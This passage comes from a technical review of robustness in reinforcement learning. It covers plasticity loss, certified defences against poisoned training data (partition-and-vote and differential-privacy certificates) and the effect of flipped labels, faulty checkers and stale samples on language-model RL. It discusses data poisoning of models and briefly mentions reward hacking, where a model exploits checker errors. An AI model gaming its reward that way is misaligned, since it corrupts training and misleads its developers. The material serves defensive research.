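- On walker-run, the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that it kept the agents from settling early on simple behaviour.

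Noisy actions had similar effects, but only at the highest level tested.

The divergence of bootstrapped learning discussed earlier was a worse failure than gradual loss of plasticity, and noise made it more likely. With the noisiest observations on quadruped-run, the Q-values of plain SAC grew enormously and training never recovered. Diverging values also produce very large targets, which damage plasticity, so the two failures are hard to separate. On humanoid-walk, the values did not diverge.

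Resets improved the combined score at every level of observation and action noise. Their advantage grew with observation noise but not with action noise. One would expect the growth if plasticity matters more when data are noisy, but part of it may come from the scoring, which divides by how far the best average return at each noise level is above random. A lead of 100 points counts as 0.125 if the best return is 800 above random, but as 0.5 if it is 200 above.

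Bordne and Biedenkapp provide the most direct evidence on how noise and changing data interact, but they tested only a mild form of corruption, in which every observation was slightly wrong, the errors averaged to zero, and no adversary chose them. They also found only a correlation across runs between plasticity and returns, and did not test the mechanism directly.

### How the remedies compare

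Resetting the whole network worked best of the four options with noisy observations, better than combining resets with layer normalisation. But performance drops after each reset, because the agent acts with an untrained network until it relearns. *AltNet* (2025) reports that significant drops remain even if the agent has several networks and resets only one at a time. Resetting also needs a large replay buffer. PPO keeps little old data, so a full reset would make it start learning from scratch, as Dohare and colleagues point out.

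Continual backpropagation therefore resets only the least useful units. A unit's usefulness is a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. A replaced unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0, so the network's output hardly changes. In one image experiment, the method replaced about one unit of the last layer every 200 updates. With a little L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards 0, continual backpropagation prevented PPO's collapse on all three robots tested.

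L2 regularisation alone also helped, but only at strengths that kept the ant from finding better gaits. Lyle and colleagues found in 2024 that L2 regularisation and layer normalisation together worked best in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, L2 regularisation interfered with training on Atari games, while layer normalisation alone gave modest improvements. In the noise experiments, layer normalisation mainly stopped the values from diverging, and the networks still lost some plasticity.

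Learning-rate rewarming leaves the network's knowledge in place. The 2025 paper by Lyle and colleagues rescales the weights to their original length after each update, so that growing weights don't reduce the effective step size. It also repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. On Atari games with few updates per step, agents recovered faster from rewarming than from resets and usually ended with higher scores, but lowering the rate just once worked about as well. With more frequent updates, repeated rewarming made training unstable in some games. Rewarming only during the first 40 million frames and then keeping the rate low gave large and consistent improvements.

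The best remedy also depends on the type of network. In Liu and Mou's experiments, L2 regularisation kept a large convolutional network trainable but not a small fully connected one, and resetting inactive units did little to help a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

### Resets and provable restarts

Resetting a network is similar to the restarts used in algorithms with proven regret bounds, since both remove the effects of the past but require relearning. However, those algorithms discard their data along with their estimates when they restart, while a network reset normally erases the weights and keeps the replay buffer.

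After a reset, the new network can learn equally from early and late transitions, which removes the primacy bias. However, the buffer still contains any transitions that are outdated because the environment has changed or that an adversary has altered. Discounting old samples reduces the influence of outdated data but does not reset the network's weights.

The timing also differs, because algorithms such as MASTER and DARLING restart when a test detects a change, while most network resets follow a fixed schedule. Rewarming can also rely on a test, as in an image experiment where Lyle and colleagues raised the learning rate whenever a standard change detector detected a shift in the training loss. In reinforcement learning, such a shift would be harder to interpret, because the loss also changes when the agent's policy or targets change.

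*Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits* (2025) proves that reinitialising selected parts of the networks in a bandit problem bounds the dynamic regret by order √(TS), where T is the number of rounds and S the number of changes. Provable restarts have the same rate. The proof requires each reinitialisation to make the parameters as good as new. Bandits have no Bellman targets, so the bound does not cover the changes that a deep RL agent causes through its own learning.

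## Can the robustness of a trained deep agent be certified?

Most guarantees so far depend on properties that neural networks lack or that nobody can check, such as Bellman completeness. Certificates avoid these assumptions by proving something weaker. They compare an agent with the one that the same training method would have produced from slightly different data, rather than with the best possible policy. For example, a certificate might guarantee that an agent would still brake in a given situation even if an adversary had added any ten trajectories to its training data.

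Certificates against test-time attacks are more common than certificates for training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes test-time certification as mature and the certification of training as comparatively under-explored.

### Fifty policies and a vote

The first practical certificates for offline RL with corrupted training data came from Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*. Their method treats training as a black box, so it works with any deep RL algorithm:

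1. Split the trajectories into, say, 50 separate parts. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part, using only the contents of that trajectory.
2. Train one policy on each part.
3. In every state, let the 50 policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.

With the fixed formula, adding or removing a trajectory changes only one part, and so at most one policy. The proof assumes the worst case, in which that policy may now vote for any action. If the method instead dealt out the trajectories in order, one extra trajectory near the start would shift all the later ones and could change all 50 policies.

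Suppose 35 policies vote to go left and 15 to go right. Each changed policy can take one vote from left and give it to right. After K changes, left therefore has at least 35 − K votes and right has at most 15 + K. Left is still level or ahead if

35 − K ≥ 15 + K, which means K ≤ 10

At K = 10 the vote is tied at 25 each, and a fixed order of actions breaks the tie. If the tie goes to right, the action withstands only nine changes.

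Replacing a trajectory can count as two changes, because the formula may assign the new version to a different part. One policy then loses a true trajectory and another gains a false one. The action therefore withstands ten additions or removals but only five arbitrary replacements. In the Atari experiments, the formula sums the pixel values of all frames. Falsifying only a trajectory's rewards leaves it in the same part, so the action would withstand ten such changes.

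The argument also works for a user who has only the altered dataset. If policies trained on it vote 35 to 15, every dataset within ten changes of it (nine if ties favour right) leads to the same action, including the clean original if it is that close.

### From single actions to the total return

The margin of the vote differs from state to state. In the Atari game Breakout, a wrong move just before the ball reaches the paddle can lose the ball. Suppose that 99 steps of an episode withstand ten changes but one step withstands only two. After three changes, the agent may act differently at that step and reach states it never visited in the clean run. The certificates for the later steps do not apply to those states, so the agent could lose most of its return even though 99% of its steps were stable.

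COPA therefore searches for the worst return the agent could get:

1. Start with K = 0, where the lower bound is the return of the clean run.
2. Raise K to the next value at which the adversary could change an action in some state reached so far.
3. Follow each newly possible action to the end of the episode, working out the possible actions in every new state on the way.
4. Take the lowest return on any branch as the lower bound for this K.

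COPA's rule takes all the actions into account, because comparing each one only with the leader would add branches that no attack could cause. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes and K is 5. Moving five votes from the first action to the third puts the third ahead of the first, by 6 to 5, but the second still has 9 votes, so the third cannot win.

The bound is still conservative, because the search allows a different group of K policies to be corrupted in each state, whereas a real attack would affect the same group throughout. The search also requires a deterministic environment, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues therefore limited it to the first 400 steps of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and the first 75 steps of Breakout. The clean returns over these steps were only 4 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout.

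### What voting can certify

The table shows results for 50 DQN policies on the two games and on Highway, a driving simulator. The last column gives the number of changes that an action withstood, averaged over all steps.

| Environment | Return of one agent trained on all the data | Return of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
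| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 |

The policies mostly agree in Freeway because moving forward is nearly always right. They disagree more often in Breakout, which requires frequent changes of direction.

Counting votes from the last few states, not only the current one, can widen the margin. In one example, six policies split 3 to 3 in the current state but 36 to 6 over the last seven states, so the vote withstands two changes instead of none. This helped on Freeway, where the best action rarely changes, but on Breakout, counting votes over four states cut the return from 60 to 15.

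Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies withstands at most 25 changes. That is 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset, compared with the 30% corruption in the experiments of He and colleagues. More policies would raise the limit, but each would have less data. Withstanding 30% false trajectories would require at least 60% as many policies as trajectories, even if every vote were unanimous and each false trajectory affected only one policy. Each policy would then have fewer than two trajectories on average.

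Other methods may not do much better than partitioning and voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean samples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about N/n false samples in a training set of N. For a task that takes 1,000 trajectories to learn, the limit would be about 0.1% of the data. Partitioning and voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if the policies learn as efficiently as possible. The conjecture concerns classification, but the same trade-off appears in COPA.

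*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates of this kind to language models. These certificates cover an agent's choice of tool calls when 0.5% of the training data are false.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Another approach trains every policy with added noise, so that no single record can have much influence. It uses differential privacy, a condition that researchers developed to protect people whose records go into a statistic or a trained model. A randomised training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of policies,

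Pr[the policy trained on D is in S] ≤ e^η · Pr[the policy trained on D′ is in S] + δ

Here η limits the relative change in any probability, and δ allows for a small exception. (Papers usually write ε instead of η.)

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) turns this condition into certificates. A record can be a single transition or a whole trajectory. Before each update, the method clips every record's contribution to a fixed maximum length, then adds random noise to the total. The guarantee comes from the clipping and the noise, so it does not depend on which functions the network can represent.

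If δ is 0 and returns cannot be negative, changing one trajectory can reduce the probability of any outcome, and therefore the expected return, by at most a factor of e^η. After r changes, the agent keeps at least a fraction e^(−rη) of its expected return. With η = 0.01, it keeps at least half after 69 changes, but with η = 1, a single change could remove up to 63%.

Actions work similarly. Suppose that 90% of training runs would produce a policy that goes left and 10% one that goes right. Left stays ahead as long as

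0.9 · e^(−rη) > 0.1 · e^(rη)

With η = 0.01, this holds for up to 109 changes.

The return certificate doesn't require searching through possible episodes, so it also covers random environments and continuous actions. But it applies to the average over training runs, and the policy from a single run could do worse than the certified value.

### Noise compared with voting

Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies for each setting and also ran COPA with 50 parts on the same data. The table shows their results for DQN, with the average number of changed trajectories that an action withstood.

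| Method | Freeway: return | Freeway: changes | Breakout: return | Breakout: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.1 | None certified | 385.4 | None certified |
| COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

Liu and colleagues' noise-based method gave certificates almost six times as large as COPA's on Freeway but only slightly larger on Breakout, at about the same return. The difference is greater for replaced trajectories, because each replacement counts as two changes in COPA and as one in Liu and colleagues' method.

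For the total return on Freeway, they report that their method guarantees at least half of the clean performance with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages seem to refer to different datasets, so the improvement is about sevenfold in number of trajectories, rather than the roughly 900-fold that the percentages suggest. Their dataset has 976 trajectories, of which 7.17% is 70, while the figure for COPA matches about 10 of the 121,892 trajectories in COPA's original dataset.

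The highest certified rates were on the simulated half-cheetah, where the method trained IQL on 2,000 trajectories. The average return on clean data was 96.5 without noise and 87.0 with medium noise. The table compares the certified return under medium noise with the agents' actual return when the rewards in some trajectories were random or had their signs reversed.

| False trajectories | Certified return | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
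|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

These rates are much closer to those in the empirical tests, but at 20% the certificate guarantees only about a quarter of the clean return. The measured returns are much higher, partly because neither attack was the worst possible.

The certificates also depend heavily on the method used to add up the privacy loss over thousands of updates. Liu and colleagues mainly use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that bounds this total more tightly. With the standard definition above, the Freeway agents with medium noise were certified to withstand an average of only 0.7 changed trajectories, compared with 58.7 under the Rényi variant.

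Their estimate of the clean return also has a problem. They subtract a margin for chance that assumes 500 independent episodes, but the episodes came from only 50 policies, which played ten each. Counting only the 50 policies as independent raises the margin from 9% to 28% of the largest possible return.

### A certified agent can still be a bad one

Certificates can improve while the agent gets worse. For example, an agent that always moves forward, whatever its data contain, would have a perfect certificate. With high noise on Breakout, C51, another deep Q-learning method, withstood more changed trajectories (21.7), but its return fell to 103, from 389 without noise.

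Running many policies is also slower than running one. With 50 policies and a vote over a variable number of recent states, COPA needed 79 seconds for a Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

A certificate also does not show how many trajectories are false. The user has to judge whether that number is likely to be below the certified one, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the data alone may not be enough to tell.

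Following the training process step by step, instead of treating it as a black box, might give tighter certificates. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes methods that bound the effect of false data on training in this way. The exact method from 2026 encodes the false data, every gradient step and the final test in one optimisation problem, for a fixed starting network and order of data. Neither is designed for RL, where the Bellman targets would also vary with the network's weights.

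### Online learning and changing environments

Both COPA and the method of Liu and colleagues require a fixed dataset. If the agent learns online, a false reward in one episode can change how it acts in the next. This would change the data that all 50 policies receive afterwards, so one alteration could affect every vote.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) certify learning against an adversary that watches the learner and adapts (*Keeping up with dynamic attackers*). They treat the attack as a decision problem in which the state is the learner's current parameters and each action is a false data point. An upper limit on the adversary's long-run average reward then limits the harm. The framework applies to any learning algorithm in principle, but they could compute the limit only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. For a deep agent, the state would include every weight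 in the network.

Privacy may offer another route to certification. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) studies online learning in which each episode comes from a different user. Its privacy condition limits how much one user's data can affect the final policy and the agent's actions with other users. Liu and colleagues' argument might turn such a condition into a certificate against false episodes.

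For changing environments, *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies safety on an earlier task while the agent adapts to a new one. It finds a region of network weights in which the policy provably meets the earlier task's safety constraints, within the range of situations in the demonstration data. If an update would take the weights outside this region, the method moves them back into it. In two small grid worlds, the agent adapted to new tasks and stayed safe on the old one. The guarantee does not cover the agent's return on the new task or false records in the demonstrations.

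## How do wrong feedback and outdated samples affect reinforcement learning of language models?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the prompt is the starting state, the model is the policy and its answer is the action. Each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy gradient method such as PPO trains the language model on the predicted rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running unit tests. This approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),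 mostly uses GRPO. Within each group of answers to a prompt, answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight answers pass, each of them gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely.

A mislabelled comparison or a faulty checker produces a false reward. There is no real counterpart to the false next states that did the most damage to offline robot agents, because the next state is the text so far plus one more token. Non-stationarity arises when a model trains on answers from an older version of itself, or when people's preferences change after they give feedback.

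### A guarantee for corrupted comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an adversary inspect a dataset of comparisons and alter a fraction ε of them, including the behaviour that people compared. They assume a linear MDP with known features. They also assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a sigmoid function of the difference in total reward. Their method has three steps:

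1. Find the reward weights that best explain a share 1 − ε of the comparisons, ignoring the rest. The algorithm alternates between choosing which comparisons to keep and refitting the weights.
2. Collect all the weights that explain the data almost as well.
3. Choose a policy that does well under the most pessimistic of these weights, using a corruption-robust offline algorithm.

If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the third step needs no pessimism about the weights, and the loss grows only slightly faster than ε. Under a weaker coverage condition, the loss is of order νH²d^(3/2)√ε, where ν measures coverage. Both results require a large dataset and a known ε.

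The second bound is of little use for a real language model. Suppose an answer counts as a single step (H = 1) and there are 100 features. Rewards can then be at most √100 = 10 in size, so no policy can lose more than 20. Ignoring ν and constants, the bound falls below 20 only if ε is below 0.04%. With 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a language model, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only if fewer than one comparison in four million is false. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

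### Correcting for a known rate of flipped labels

If labels flip at random, a much simpler correction works. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from DPO's loss for one comparison, −log σ(m). Here σ is the sigmoid function, and m measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. Let L be the loss with the recorded label and L′ the loss with the label reversed. If a known fraction ε of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is

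((1 − ε) · L − ε · L′) / (1 − 2ε)

For example, let ε be 20% and m be 1 under the true label. The ordinary DPO loss is 0.313 with the true label and 1.313 with the flipped one, so it averages 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513, which is too high. The corrected loss is −0.020 when the recorded label is true and 1.646 when it is flipped. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.646 = 0.313, the same as with clean labels.

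The correction is right only on average, and dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies random variation. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, ignoring coverage and other factors, the suboptimality is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for n comparisons. Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The theorem assumes that every label flips with the same probability, that the policy is log-linear in known features, and that the starting model's answers cover those features. For neural networks, their bound on the error in the weights has an extra term that does not shrink with more data.

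When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, its average reward was 0.99 with the correction and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Applying the correction to a reward model instead raised the result of PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. The flips in these tests were random, as the theorem assumes, but human annotators probably make more mistakes on some prompts than on others.

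One can also reweight comparisons without estimating a flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that ordinary DPO tolerates noise in single answers but not flipped pairs, and describes a reweighting method called Dr. DPO. However, *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a flipped pair can keep influencing Dr. DPO even when the model assigns the label a probability close to zero.

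### Random errors in automatic checkers

A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. In one test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

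In the variant of GRPO described earlier, random errors multiply the average gradient by the factor

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

For the two checkers above, J is about 0.90 and 0.50. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO in a simplified model in which the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is 0, the language model learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

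In their experiments, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy at writing Python programs rose or fell depending on the sign of J. But real training runs end before a model that learns slowly has caught up. Gupta and Joshi also point out that many developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, training settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

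### How much accuracy do false rewards cost?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The table compares their results with those for three other models. The score is the average share of unit tests passed for Qwen3 and the percentage of problems solved for the others.

| Model and task | Errors during training | Points lost compared with clean training |
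|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Python | All rewards reversed in 10% of groups | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | All rewards reversed in 30% of groups | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | Rewards reversed for 10% of single answers | 3.6 (best scores) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | J = 0.3, mostly false negatives | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | J = 0.3, mostly false positives | 6.2 |
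| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Every reference answer wrong | 9.0 |

Some of these losses are small compared with the model's gain from training. Qwen3 8B rose from 48.7 points to about 89 with clean rewards. But Qwen2.5-3B scored only 20.8 with clean rewards, so its 4.8-point loss was almost a quarter of its score.

Reversing all the rewards in a group does little harm because it only changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update still points the right way, at 60% of its normal size. Errors in the rewards for individual answers change which answers in the group look best. If 10% of individual rewards are wrong, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one false reward, whereas reversing 10% of whole groups leaves the other 90% correct.

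Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time a problem came up again, so errors on the same problem could cancel out over time, unlike those from a wrong answer key, which repeat every time.

The confidence intervals are wide, partly because most settings had few runs. With 20% of groups reversed, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The validation set also had only 90 problems. The penalty for answers without a proper code block stayed correct throughout, so part of the training signal was never corrupted.

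Other models are less tolerant of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In other experiments, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. Part of that drop may come from leaving clipping out of the training set-up.

### Errors with a pattern

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that real checkers make systematic rather than random errors. In its audit, one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in different notation. A model trained with the strictest configuration would miss many rewards for correct answers just because of its notation.

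Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones at the same rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) inserted them into a perfect checker for arithmetic. Depending on the pattern of errors, training slowed down, stopped improving too early or collapsed. If a model learns to exploit errors that increase its reward, the problem becomes reward hacking, which needs different remedies.

But systematic errors are not always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the incomplete unit tests that come with MBPP, which accept some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these false positives raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

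Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and ended at 65.2, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. The small judge recognised more than 90% of passing tests, so recognising correct work was not enough to prevent the decline. These were single runs, and they don't show which of the judge's errors caused it.

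### Did the model learn from the noisy rewards at all?

A model can improve on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so a model should learn nothing from them. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

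Researchers have offered three explanations:

- The model could already solve many of these problems by reasoning in code, and GRPO's clipping strengthened this habit whatever the rewards were.
- The model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, whereas Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
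- Stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Gains also appeared in some models outside the Qwen family, and the effect of clipping seems too small to explain them.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In either of the first two cases, a small loss under noisy rewards would be weak evidence that the model had learned from those rewards.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* raises another objection. Earlier researchers had reported that training on entirely wrong reference answers came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, but the paper found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers in their training data were correct. With these removed, training caused the larger losses described earlier, and the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The same pattern held on two benchmarks released after the model,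 which it could not have memorised.

The wrong answers in this dataset were the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer throughout training, whereas random false rewards go to a different one each time.

Corrections based on error rates did not solve this. With half of the reference answers wrong, all five improved algorithms the paper tested stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below clean training, including a correction that received the true error rates. That correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but here they also depended on the question.

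Human mistakes had a similar effect. In a sample of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries, 372 contained errors. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original examples instead of corrected ones. This is good evidence that real errors matter in large models too, although the 62% error rate is far above the rates at which Plesner and colleagues saw little harm.

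### How old may the samples be?

Writing long answers takes most of the time in reinforcement learning of language models. If the system waits for the slowest answer before each update, many processors stand idle. Asynchronous systems therefore keep writing answers with an older copy of the model while the current one trains. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes answers that become outdated while the model is still writing them from finished answers that become outdated while waiting to be used. A strict age limit keeps the data fresh but makes parts of the system wait.

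GRPO partly corrects for old answers with the importance ratio ρ, which is the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each token, the objective uses the smaller of

ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A

where clip limits ρ to the given range. With c = 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. With a negative advantage, it stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping does not limit changes in the wrong direction, though. If A is −1 and the token has become five times as likely since the old model wrote it, the smaller value is −5 rather than −1.2, so this token has a large effect on the update.

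In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured when training with clipping fails. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems and replaced the old copy after every S updates, so it was at most S − 1 updates behind. The table shows how many updates each run lasted before its reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

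| Updates between copies (S) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on S times the learning rate, not on the age of the data alone. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. With S = 32, lowering the learning rate slightly further, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, kept the larger model stable for about 1,400 updates. Keeping training stable with data twice as old therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

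Among runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. Several runs that later collapsed improved at first. Qwen3-8B with S = 16 followed the same pattern but took twice as long to collapse at each rate.

Song and colleagues prove that old data distort the average update by at most an amount proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates since the last copy. As with a variation budget, the total change matters rather than the elapsed time. The proof assumes that the update changes smoothly near the current weights, and the bound doesn't show that a collapse must follow. They ran most settings only once. The main experiment had no runs with fully up-to-date data, so it can't show whether the two highest learning rates would have failed even with such data.

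Correcting for whole answers instead of single tokens means multiplying the tokens' ratios together. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio for the answer is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. A few answers can then dominate an update. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) capped this ratio at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking method it tested, but training still collapsed on data that were ten steps old.

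Slightly old data seem harmless. In *DORA* (2026), answers from the previous version of the model were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the current version. The gap disappeared when problems of equal difficulty were compared. Hard problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model is next updated. However, this analysis compares the quality of the answers, not how well a model learns from them.

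### When preferences change

Even a model trained on fresh answers may follow preferences that people no longer have if the comparisons between answers are outdated. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to this problem with NS-DPO, which gives older comparisons exponentially less weight. As with discounting in changing bandit problems, a stronger discount reduces the influence of stale data but leaves less data to learn from. NS-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in a simulation with log-linear policies, the setting that its theory covers. The paper also tests it on Llama 2, but the researchers introduced the drift themselves. The right discount depends on how fast real preferences change, which is still an empirical question.

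### What carries over from other deep agents

The natural robustness of policy gradients to small random errors carries over best to language models, as does the limit on what an algorithm can do without outside information about the errors. The guarantee of Mandal and colleagues and the correction of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues both require the error rate. Errors don't spread through Bellman targets in GRPO or DPO, because neither method uses them.

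These experiments provide little evidence on loss of plasticity because they measured rewards and accuracy rather than the ability to learn new tasks. The longest runs of Song and colleagues lasted about 1,400 updates, while the simulated ant collapsed only after millions of steps. None of the experiments above varied false rewards and the age of the data together, although asynchronous training with an imperfect checker involves both.

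The evidence on false rewards also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents with faulty checkers on long, multi-step tasks.
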